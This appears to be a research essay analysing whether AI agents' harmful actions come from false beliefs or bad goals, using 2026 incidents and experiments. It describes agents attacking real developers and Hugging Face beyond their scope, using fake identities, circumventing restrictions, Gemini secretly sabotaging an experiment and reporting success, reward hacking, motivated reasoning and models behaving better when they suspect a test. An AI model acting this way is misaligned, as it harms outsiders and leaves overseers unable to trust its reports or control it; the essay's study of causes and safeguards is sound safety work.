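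By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming more than a false belief. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both this incident and the company's own to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic later called Mythos 5's behaviour towards the developer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

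### Reruns with the mistake corrected

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the developer was real. They condensed the agent's history into a summary, as software does on long tasks, ending just before it submitted the malicious code. In the summary, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another language model simulated the results of its commands. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 separately whether attacking would harm a real person.

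After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the additions had no effect on what it did. Even with all 16, it prepared or attempted another attack in all 25 runs. This fell to 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

By the counterfactual test, the attempted harm, like Agent B's deletion, resulted from the agent's goals. Mythos 5 gave considerable weight to a direct order but apparently very little to the developer's interests.

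This result doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI attack, where one line of output confirming that the machine was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. One possible reason is that the line arrived as fresh evidence, while the additions to the summary appeared alongside a detailed record of an attack already under way. Mythos 5 may also have lost the corrected belief. The researchers asked it about the developer after each turn of the 25 runs, and it said more and more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An agent that has been told the truth may therefore no longer believe it by the time it acts, which makes the counterfactual test harder to apply.

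Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Many of these attacks may have been careless rather than reckless. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs contained no written sign that the agent recognised a risk.

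Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than any other model when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged, although many human developers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the developer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must be solvable, which assumes that attacking the developer was the solution.

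All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", much like the biased reasoning Anthropic described. They point out that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the errors all pointing the same way is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real, and arguments that the developer was simulated were therefore more likely to be bad whatever the model's motives. A better test would include cases where the convenient conclusion is also true, to see whether the model still argues badly.

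### Are newer models better behaved, or more suspicious?

In analyses published on 23 October 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

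Part of the institute's evidence comes from 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its scope. They also looked at the reasons the models gave in their chains of thought for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
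|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is weak evidence about its goals, because it mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same goals might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

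Newer models aren't always better behaved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may behave differently on real systems, but its attacks were still outside the scope it had been given.

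The newer Claude models' low rates are hard to interpret because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, also well below the rate for the newer Claude models.

This is the problem of belief and goal again, except that now a belief may explain good behaviour. Let q be the probability an agent gives to being in a test of its conduct, and K the cost it expects if it fails that test. If completing the task is worth 1, and p and H are the chance and weight of real harm as before, the value of attacking is

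1 − pH − qK

An agent may stop attacking because training has raised H, the weight it gives to harm, or because q, the chance it gives to being in a test, has risen. Suppose an agent is certain its target is real but gives the harm a weight of only 0.5. If K is 20 and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a test, attacking is worth 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it holds back. In a real job where it thinks the chance is 0.1%, attacking is worth 0.48, so it goes ahead. An agent with H at 1,000 would hold back both times. These numbers are invented, but two agents that differ in this way could get the same score in a test and behave very differently outside it.

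Suspecting a simulation can have the opposite effect, because it lowers p. A single run can include both suspicions, and researchers can't assume they cancel out.

The reasons the newer models gave support Anthropic's explanation. Opus 5, for instance, called one possible attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". But a model that suspected someone was grading its conduct could have written the same thing.

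The reruns of the real incident give some reason for doubt. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever delivered an attack in the simulated challenges, but in the reruns they often continued one that Mythos 5 had begun. They may have been less suspicious in the reruns, or may have been following the pattern of the earlier work. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that, in the October analyses, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks already under way almost never stopped. Opus 5.5 did hold back in the reruns, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

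UK AISI says it can't separate the two explanations, but it doesn't claim that training had no effect. Training could also have made the models both more concerned about harm and better at recognising tests. The low rates are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about what these models would do when they don't suspect a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were also doing a security exercise when they attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI had tried to isolate them, so they first had to work around technical controls. An agent told to hack might mistake those controls for part of the challenge. However, METR's investigation in August found a motive that doesn't depend on such a mistake.

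METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents that could already produce the answers worried that a scorer would reject any they had found by an unintended route. The exercise's published code includes such a check, though OpenAI may have used a version without it. METR also estimated that 30–40% of the programs the agents had to break into couldn't be exploited in the intended way.

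The agents may therefore have been wrong about how OpenAI would score them. But that wouldn't make the attack a harm caused by a mistaken belief, because the relevant facts are that Hugging Face was a real company and hadn't agreed to be attacked.

At least one agent recognised the problem when it saw that another had apparently uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face. It wrote "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it" and took no part. An agent in the exercise could therefore recognise the danger, though this doesn't prove that the others did. Another agent, which had helped with the attack, refused to go along with a plan to trick people. METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans, whereas Mythos 5 put a great deal of effort into deceiving the developer and the people reviewing its code.

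METR could not test these explanations properly because OpenAI restricted the inquiry to activity between 7 and 13 July and to an agreed list of seven questions. The list left out why the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. According to OpenAI, agents also compromised its own research infrastructure on 19 July, after the period METR could examine.

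OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model in the attack, so METR couldn't question it or rerun it with edited evidence. The investigators originally had two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model analysing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose.

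The transcripts suggest that the agents' goals caused the harm, because the agents were pursuing a good score at the expense of a real company, Hugging Face. But nobody has published a rerun that tests this explanation by telling the same model that Hugging Face is real and has not consented.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious behaviour, some of it on US government websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and gives few details to protect the organisations involved. It groups the cases into four categories, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

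| What Claude did | False belief that might explain it | What would point to its goals instead |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server was part of a test | It knew that the server belonged to an outsider |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The site was a copy, or nobody would read the form | It knew that a real person would have to deal with the form |
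| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | It had permission to use the data | It understood that the restriction applied to it |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool | The limits were a technical fault | It understood that they were deliberate |

The last two categories are the hardest to put down to a mistake about the environment. A restriction is evidence that access isn't permitted, whether or not the website is real. Claude might still have misunderstood the restriction's purpose, so these cases may involve a mistake about what people wanted.

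In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. If Haiku took the site for a practice copy, inventing a tip may have seemed a harmless way to complete the form. If it knew that detectives might read the tip, it gave too little weight to wasting their time or misleading an investigation. The public accounts don't show which it was. Rerunning the model on a copy of the form, with a notice that detectives read every tip, would help tell the two explanations apart.

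## When does a mistaken belief point back to the agent's goals?

A mistaken belief points back to an agent's goals when the agent would have read the same evidence correctly if less had depended on the answer. The counterfactual test can't detect this, because it covers only what the agent would have done with the right belief, not how it came to have the wrong one. Criminal courts have to consider both, because a defendant who says "I didn't know" may have had no reason to suspect anything or may have deliberately avoided finding out.

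### What criminal law asks about a mistake

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It has influenced American law most through its definitions of culpability, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). The Code sets out four guilty states of mind, which fit the agents in the deletion example fairly well.

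| State of mind | Meaning in the Code | An agent that deletes production data |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | Deletes the volume in order to destroy the data |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Agent B, which knows the volume is production |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Agent C, which sees a 5% chance of production |
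| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | An agent that reads one configuration file four times and counts it as four checks |

If an agent makes four independent checks and deletes production data because all four labels were wrong, it has made a reasonable mistake and has none of these states of mind. Agent A could be negligent or blameless, depending on how it reached its estimate of 0.01%.

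Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest but foolish mistake is a defence to a charge of knowingly destroying data, but not of negligently destroying it. A person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless that person "actually believes" it is false. The Code also defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding, so people can be at fault for what they believe as well as for acting on it.

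A mistake is also a weaker defence if the person would still have been guilty of another offence had their belief been true. The Code then reduces the offence to the one they thought they were committing. The PocketOS agent is a rough parallel, because even deleting a staging volume would have broken its user's rule. But Mythos 5 had no stated scope in Anthropic's exercise, so it would have broken no explicit limit if the internet had been simulated.

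Wilful blindness comes closest to a belief that serves a goal. *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court patent case, explains the doctrine. Pentalpha bought SEB's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found none. The Court treated Pentalpha as knowing about the patent because the company believed there was a high probability that one existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Merely disregarding a known risk would not have been enough. An AI agent would meet both conditions if it thought a storage volume probably held production data and asked a second model to approve deleting it, but deliberately left the volume's label out of the request.

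### Was Mythos 5 careless, reckless or wilfully blind?

At action 81 of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 noticed that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next passage of reasoning, it decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. So it had recognised the risk that it was acting on the real internet before anyone asked about it.

When Anthropic's researchers questioned a copy of the agent from that point in the run, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. After they reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

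The lower figure doesn't justify the attack either. With the weights from the deletion example, the expected value of going ahead is −9 at a 1% chance and −19 at 2%. An agent that attacks on either estimate is reckless in the Code's sense, if a security exercise doesn't justify such a risk to strangers.

Mythos 5 also offered better arguments. It said that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, that it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine, and that its package would only gather information. The agent in the real run had made no such promises. When asked for a phone number, it spent about 260 actions trying to get one, and it later entered a security firm's database using credentials that its package had collected.

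The researchers put the same challenge to Mythos 5 elsewhere in the run, whenever it had conceded some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It did this eight times as often as it stopped or scaled back, which happened in 7% of cases. The challenge contained no new evidence about the internet. It only made it hard for the model to continue with its plan while admitting that the harm might be real.

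Anthropic argues that because such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That doesn't follow, because people can honestly revise an estimate on reflection, and a model asked for a number may not have had one in mind. A fairer test would also challenge the low estimates by asking the model why it was so sure, and check whether it raises them as readily as it lowers the high ones.

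Wilful blindness fits less well than recklessness. By its own estimates, Mythos 5 never thought a real target was highly probable, and failing to test whether the internet was real isn't the same as taking steps to avoid finding out. The model came closest to wilful blindness in five passages where it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real, but it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them.

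There is a good case that the agent was negligent, even if its belief was sincere. Anthropic admitted in its July report, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, that a person who did so much work to publish the package would probably have realised that PyPI was real. This is close to the Code's test of what a reasonable person would have noticed. The post goes further and treats a model's failure to change its mind as evidence of misalignment, but a poor reasoner with good goals would do the same. To blame the goals, an investigator needs evidence that they affected how the agent interpreted what it saw.

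### How a goal can produce a false belief

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) calls this motivated reasoning, a term borrowed from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Someone who reasons this way starts from a desired conclusion and works towards it, stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against it. This need not involve lying. A model could write down exactly how it reasoned, and believe the result, even though its reasoning was slanted from the start.

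An agent can reach a convenient belief by giving unwelcome evidence too little weight. Return to the agent that gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that its operator was wrong about internet access, then saw four independent signs of a real internet, each 20 times likelier there than in a simulation. Suppose that it treats each sign as only 20^λ times more likely, where λ is 1 for an agent that reads the evidence fairly and 0 for one that ignores it:

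odds that the internet is real = (1/9,999) × 20^(4λ)

| λ | Chance the agent gives to a real internet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.01% |

An agent that gives the harm its full weight of 1,000 stops unless λ is below about 0.19. An agent that gives the harm a weight of only 20 stops if it reads the evidence fairly, but goes ahead if λ is 0.5. A moderate bias and a moderate disregard for harm can therefore cause an attack together that neither would cause alone.

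A low λ doesn't by itself show that a goal is involved, because an agent that is slow to change its mind will discount all new evidence. The agent is biased in favour of its task if λ is lower for evidence that would end the task than for evidence that would let it continue.

An agent can also reach a convenient belief by choosing when to stop looking. In the volume example, a production volume's label reads "staging" 20% of the time. If an agent checks again after each "production" reading and stops at the first "staging" reading, it has a 67% chance of getting the answer it needs within five readings, assuming the errors are independent. It will have read the label correctly each time, and could truthfully report that the last reading was "staging".

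The internal research model did a similar search when it gave up real targets and looked for a simulated one. The search seems to have depended on pressure to finish. In reruns where the model could end the task without penalty, it always quit within four turns if the rerun began when it found its target gone. If the rerun began later, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

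Howe and Carroll showed that training can produce motivated reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B, a small language model, a fixed tendency, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate payment to a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more. One version wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

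The effect also appeared with tendencies that weren't harmful. A model trained to prefer safe options explained away instructions to take risks, and a model trained to prefer risks did the same with instructions to avoid them. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and its scores were within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled answers.

In the main version of the experiment, Howe and Carroll made rationalisation easy by asking the model for its preferred answer before taking it through the principles. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, the trend was less smooth. They ran each experiment only once. They also rewarded the unwanted tendency throughout training, which no developer would do on purpose. And their models explained away rules, whereas Mythos 5 explained away facts. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that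 a goal from training can distort later reasoning, even when nobody has rewarded the distortion.

### How Mythos 5's doubts faded

Anthropic's researchers stopped the record of the PyPI attack at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The table shows roughly how often it acknowledged that they might.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
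|---|---|
| Soon after it committed to the PyPI plan (about action 70) | 88% |
| Until about action 170 | 60% |
| By action 250 | 15% |
| From action 250 to the first compaction (about action 870) | 5–25% |
| From the first compaction to the second (about action 1690), including publication of the package | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction | 40%, settling at about 30% |

A compaction is the point at which software condenses a long record into a summary, so that the agent can keep working.

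Throughout this period, the model found one working email or payment service after another, which was growing evidence that the internet was real. An agent that read the evidence fairly should have become more doubtful that it was in a simulation, but Mythos 5 became less doubtful. An investigator who questioned the model only when it published the package would find what looked like an honest mistake, and would miss that the model had recognised the risk when it committed to the plan.

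A language model interprets each new result in light of everything already in its context, including its own earlier statements. Once Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet simulated, it may have kept interpreting new evidence that way without any motive to do so.

Anthropic's tests of what it calls a "momentum effect" support this. The researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when it had taken one turn of its own since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7, and suspects that the effect contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

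The jump after the second compaction also suggests that context mattered. The task hadn't changed, but the model's stated doubts returned once a summary had replaced the detailed record. A stable wish to finish the task can't by itself explain the jump.

Success may also have reinforced the false belief. *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, suggests that a false story can seem true to an agent because actions based on it keep working. Mythos 5 expected someone to install its package, and fifteen systems did. But security scanners on the real internet install new packages too, so the installations were poor evidence of a simulation. An agent could make this error without any bias towards its task.

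Anchoring on earlier context doesn't explain everything. The prompt had ruled out internet access from the start, so a model anchored on its earliest information should have begun with few doubts. Mythos 5 had the most doubts around the time it committed to the plan, then lost them as it carried the plan out. Earlier context also can't explain why its answers depended on who would supposedly read them, although the supposed reader may have affected what it was willing to say rather than what it believed. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but that difference is weak evidence.

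Researchers could separate the two explanations by reversing which conclusion is convenient. They could give the model a record in which it has long assumed that a system is real and therefore off limits, then show it growing evidence that the system is simulated. A model that is only anchored to its earlier assumption should be as slow to revise it as before, while a biased model should quickly conclude that it is free to attack.

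### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the bias and found no single root cause. To compare models, it built 12 simulated scenarios that tempted a model to find reasons to disregard a prohibition or a sign that its target was real. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on this measure of biased reasoning. Most earlier Claude models were worse, at about 4.5 to 5.9, while the averages were 2.4 for Mythos Preview, 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 but did severe harm far less often in the replica of the security exercise. Mythos 5 may have given less weight to harm, or it may have been better at finding ways to attack.

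Anthropic then looked for milder forms of biased reasoning during training, such as recognising a rule and arguing that it didn't apply. It found them in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7% midway through and 2.0% near the end. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Only 0.5% fell into the category Anthropic labels "This isn't real".

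A separate search found that the model excused its actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation in the roughly 0.025% of episodes mentioned earlier. When the intended solution to a task was unavailable, the model tried fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

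In the kinds of task where Anthropic tracked this excuse, Mythos 5 used it less as training went on, falling from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% near the end. Opus 5 used it more often at the end of its own training (0.21%) but scored much better on bias. Mythos 5's bias is therefore unlikely to have come simply from practising the excuse.

None of these rates rose over training, so Anthropic concludes that training did not consistently reward the behaviour. Howe and Carroll's experiment is a reason for caution about that conclusion. Their models had nothing to rationalise during training, because the conflicting principles appeared only in the tests. Training could similarly have strengthened Mythos 5's drive to finish tasks without making it rationalise more often during training. The bias would then appear only when a task had no permitted solution.

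Comparing two versions of the model from the same starting point is more informative. Anthropic took a copy of the model midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more "alignment environments". In one kind, Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then rewards the model only for accepting failure.

| Version | Mean bias score | Median |
|---|---|---|
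| Common starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

Teaching a model to accept failure changes its goals and doesn't obviously make it better at reading security certificates. If that part of the training lowered the score, then a change in goals made the model's reasoning less biased. But the environments were varied, and the score covers excuses for breaking rules as well as misread evidence. The result therefore shows one way to reduce the bias but doesn't establish what caused it.

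Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments of this kind and another without them. The second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released this version because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse results in alignment tests were within the usual variation between runs. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The penalty might also have contributed, since an agent that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

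### When the evaluator has the false belief

False beliefs held by the people who train a model can also give it bad goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training favours the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see only part of what the model did.

In the paper's main example, an agent's task is to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

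Suppose, in an invented example, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −10 because it is harder to repair. If an evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure and otherwise means the agent didn't try, they will value the log at 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

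| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Lets errors show | (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hides errors | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 | (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 |

The evaluator wants working software but rewards the agent for hiding failures. With these values, training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks there is more than a 50% chance that an error was hidden when the log shows none. The trained agent needn't be mistaken about anything. It can know that the installation failed and hide the error anyway, because rewards based on the evaluator's false belief have trained it to value a clean log.

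Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent corrects an underestimate of its work at the expense of doing what the evaluator really wants. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better by increasing the average amount by which evaluators overestimate it:

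overestimate = max(0, apparent value − true value)

The paper compares behaviour that only looks best to evaluators with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it. It proves that the first must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that evaluators choose in a particular, imperfectly rational way.

Training can sometimes correct for what evaluators can't see. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues included the evaluator's beliefs in the learning process, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see a given log. Even then, it can fail if two outcomes look identical. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide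 an error, so we can't learn from feedback how the evaluator would value each case separately.

Lang and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as detailed evidence that language models learn this kind of deception in practice. An automated grader has no beliefs, but it can have the same effect because it too scores only part of what the agent did. In one of Anthropic's examples from training, Mythos 5 decided that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but that only the final state of the file would count.

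Goals learned from flawed grading may carry over to much more serious behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. This version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the test did so. The simulated attack was much simpler than the real one, and the result doesn't show that reward hacking made the model's beliefs less accurate.

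### Are these two causes or a continuum?

The best reason to keep mistaken beliefs and bad goals separate is that they need different remedies. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make this argument about a set of simulated workplaces.

In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment that its team had decided to run. It reasoned that open resistance would fail and that it should "intervene subtly", so it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. More information about the experiment wouldn't have helped, because Gemini already understood what it was undermining.

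In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed company mislead investors. It wrote a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It never said in its reasoning that it was concealing fraud. In a different run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figures were misleading and refused to send them. It could therefore recognise the problem, but may not have done so in the run where it helped the founder. A warning about the payment might have been enough to stop it.

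The argument for a continuum is that many agents fall between these cases and can move along it during a single run. Mythos 5 recognised a risk when it committed to its plan, but seemed almost certain that there was none when it carried the plan out. How badly it reads the evidence and how little weight it gives to harm are both matters of degree, and a large fault in one can lead to the same harm even when the fault in the other is small. Labelling the agent either "mistaken" or "misaligned" would hide both the change during the run and the mix of faults.

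It makes more sense to assess an agent's belief and goal separately than to assign each incident to one category or the other. Courts use categories because they have to reach a verdict, but an investigator can report how far the agent's belief departed from the evidence, how little weight it gave to harm, and whether its goal affected its belief. To test whether Mythos 5's goal affected its belief, researchers could show it the same certificates and dates from the PyPI attack, but give it a task that it could finish only if the internet were real. If it then read the certificates correctly, its original mistake would be at least partly due to what it was trying to do.

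## Which safeguards reduce harm from mistaken beliefs?

In recent experiments, agents made far fewer harmful errors when they had to check the results of their actions, and when someone told them exactly which systems the task covered. These safeguards give the agent, or whoever approves its actions, better information. They help much less when an agent finds reasons to dismiss good information.

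### Accidents as errors in a controller's picture

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* explains accidents in terms of control, whereas engineers have traditionally explained them as chains of component failures. Her 2026 paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* applies this approach to chemical plants. A controller, which may be a person or software, has a "process model", meaning its beliefs about the current state of whatever it controls. It chooses actions based on these beliefs and updates the beliefs from feedback. Accidents can happen when the process model does not match reality, either because it was wrong from the start or because feedback was incorrect, missing or late.

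Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They had no display showing how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The safety devices worked as designed, but one shut off the gas's escape route, and the reactor exploded.

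An AI agent fits this account well. Its process model is its set of beliefs about the state of the world, and its feedback is the output of its tools. The table lists some ways these beliefs can go wrong, with a safeguard for each.

| Fault | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | A request times out, and the agent can't tell whether it took effect | Read the state back after each action |
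| Stale feedback | A file has changed since the agent read it | Check the target again just before acting, or do a dry run |
| Ambiguous name | A real company has the same name as a fictional target | Unique identifiers and machine-readable labels |
| Lost context | A rule drops out of a long record | State the scope, and repeat it before risky actions |
| Impossible task | The target has shut down | Check that the task is solvable, and let the agent stop |
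| Untested assumption | The agent takes a volume for a test copy | Approval requests that name the assumption |

Stopping isn't always safe. Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control action, as presented in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, include failing to give a necessary command and ending an action too soon. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than before.

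### Reading the state back

An agent that sends a payment and gets a timeout doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it assumes failure and tries again, it may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests software that sits between an agent and its tools. After an unclear result, the software checks the outside system for the intended effect and retries only if the effect is absent. Each request also carries a key that lets the receiving system ignore duplicates.

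One of the two simulated tasks was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that retried after errors without checking caused duplicate effects in 72% of runs, compared with 20% when the software checked first. On the other task, recording an invoice, the rate fell from 76% to 20%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying, so the check seems to account for most of the benefit. The experiment used one small model and 25 runs per condition.

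The check can also be wrong, because many databases take a moment to show a change and a check run immediately may return the old state. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "unknown", in which case the software waits. The check also has to examine a record's contents, because an invoice may exist but lack its amount.

Agents may not notice that they need to check anything. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents deliberately faulty tools in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. When the operating system denied access outright, 15% did, and in 78% the agent failed honestly. In one example, an agent that received no error message added up half the rows of a sales table and reported $32,000 as total revenue, when the answer was $48,750. Tools could prevent some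 of these mistakes by returning a warning when a result is incomplete.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which combined a stronger language model with ordinary code that compared the agent's answers with the outputs of its tools. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor made 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps on average. An early version only asked the language model whether an answer was made up, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code was more reliable, but it misses errors caused by incomplete tool outputs. If a tool returns half a table, a correct sum of those rows will still pass the check.

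Developers can also require a check before the agent can report that it has finished. In tests of agents doing computer-aided design, *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) found 22 silent failures in 156 attempts without enforced checks, compared with 5 under one form of enforced checking and 4 under another.

### Checking the target before acting

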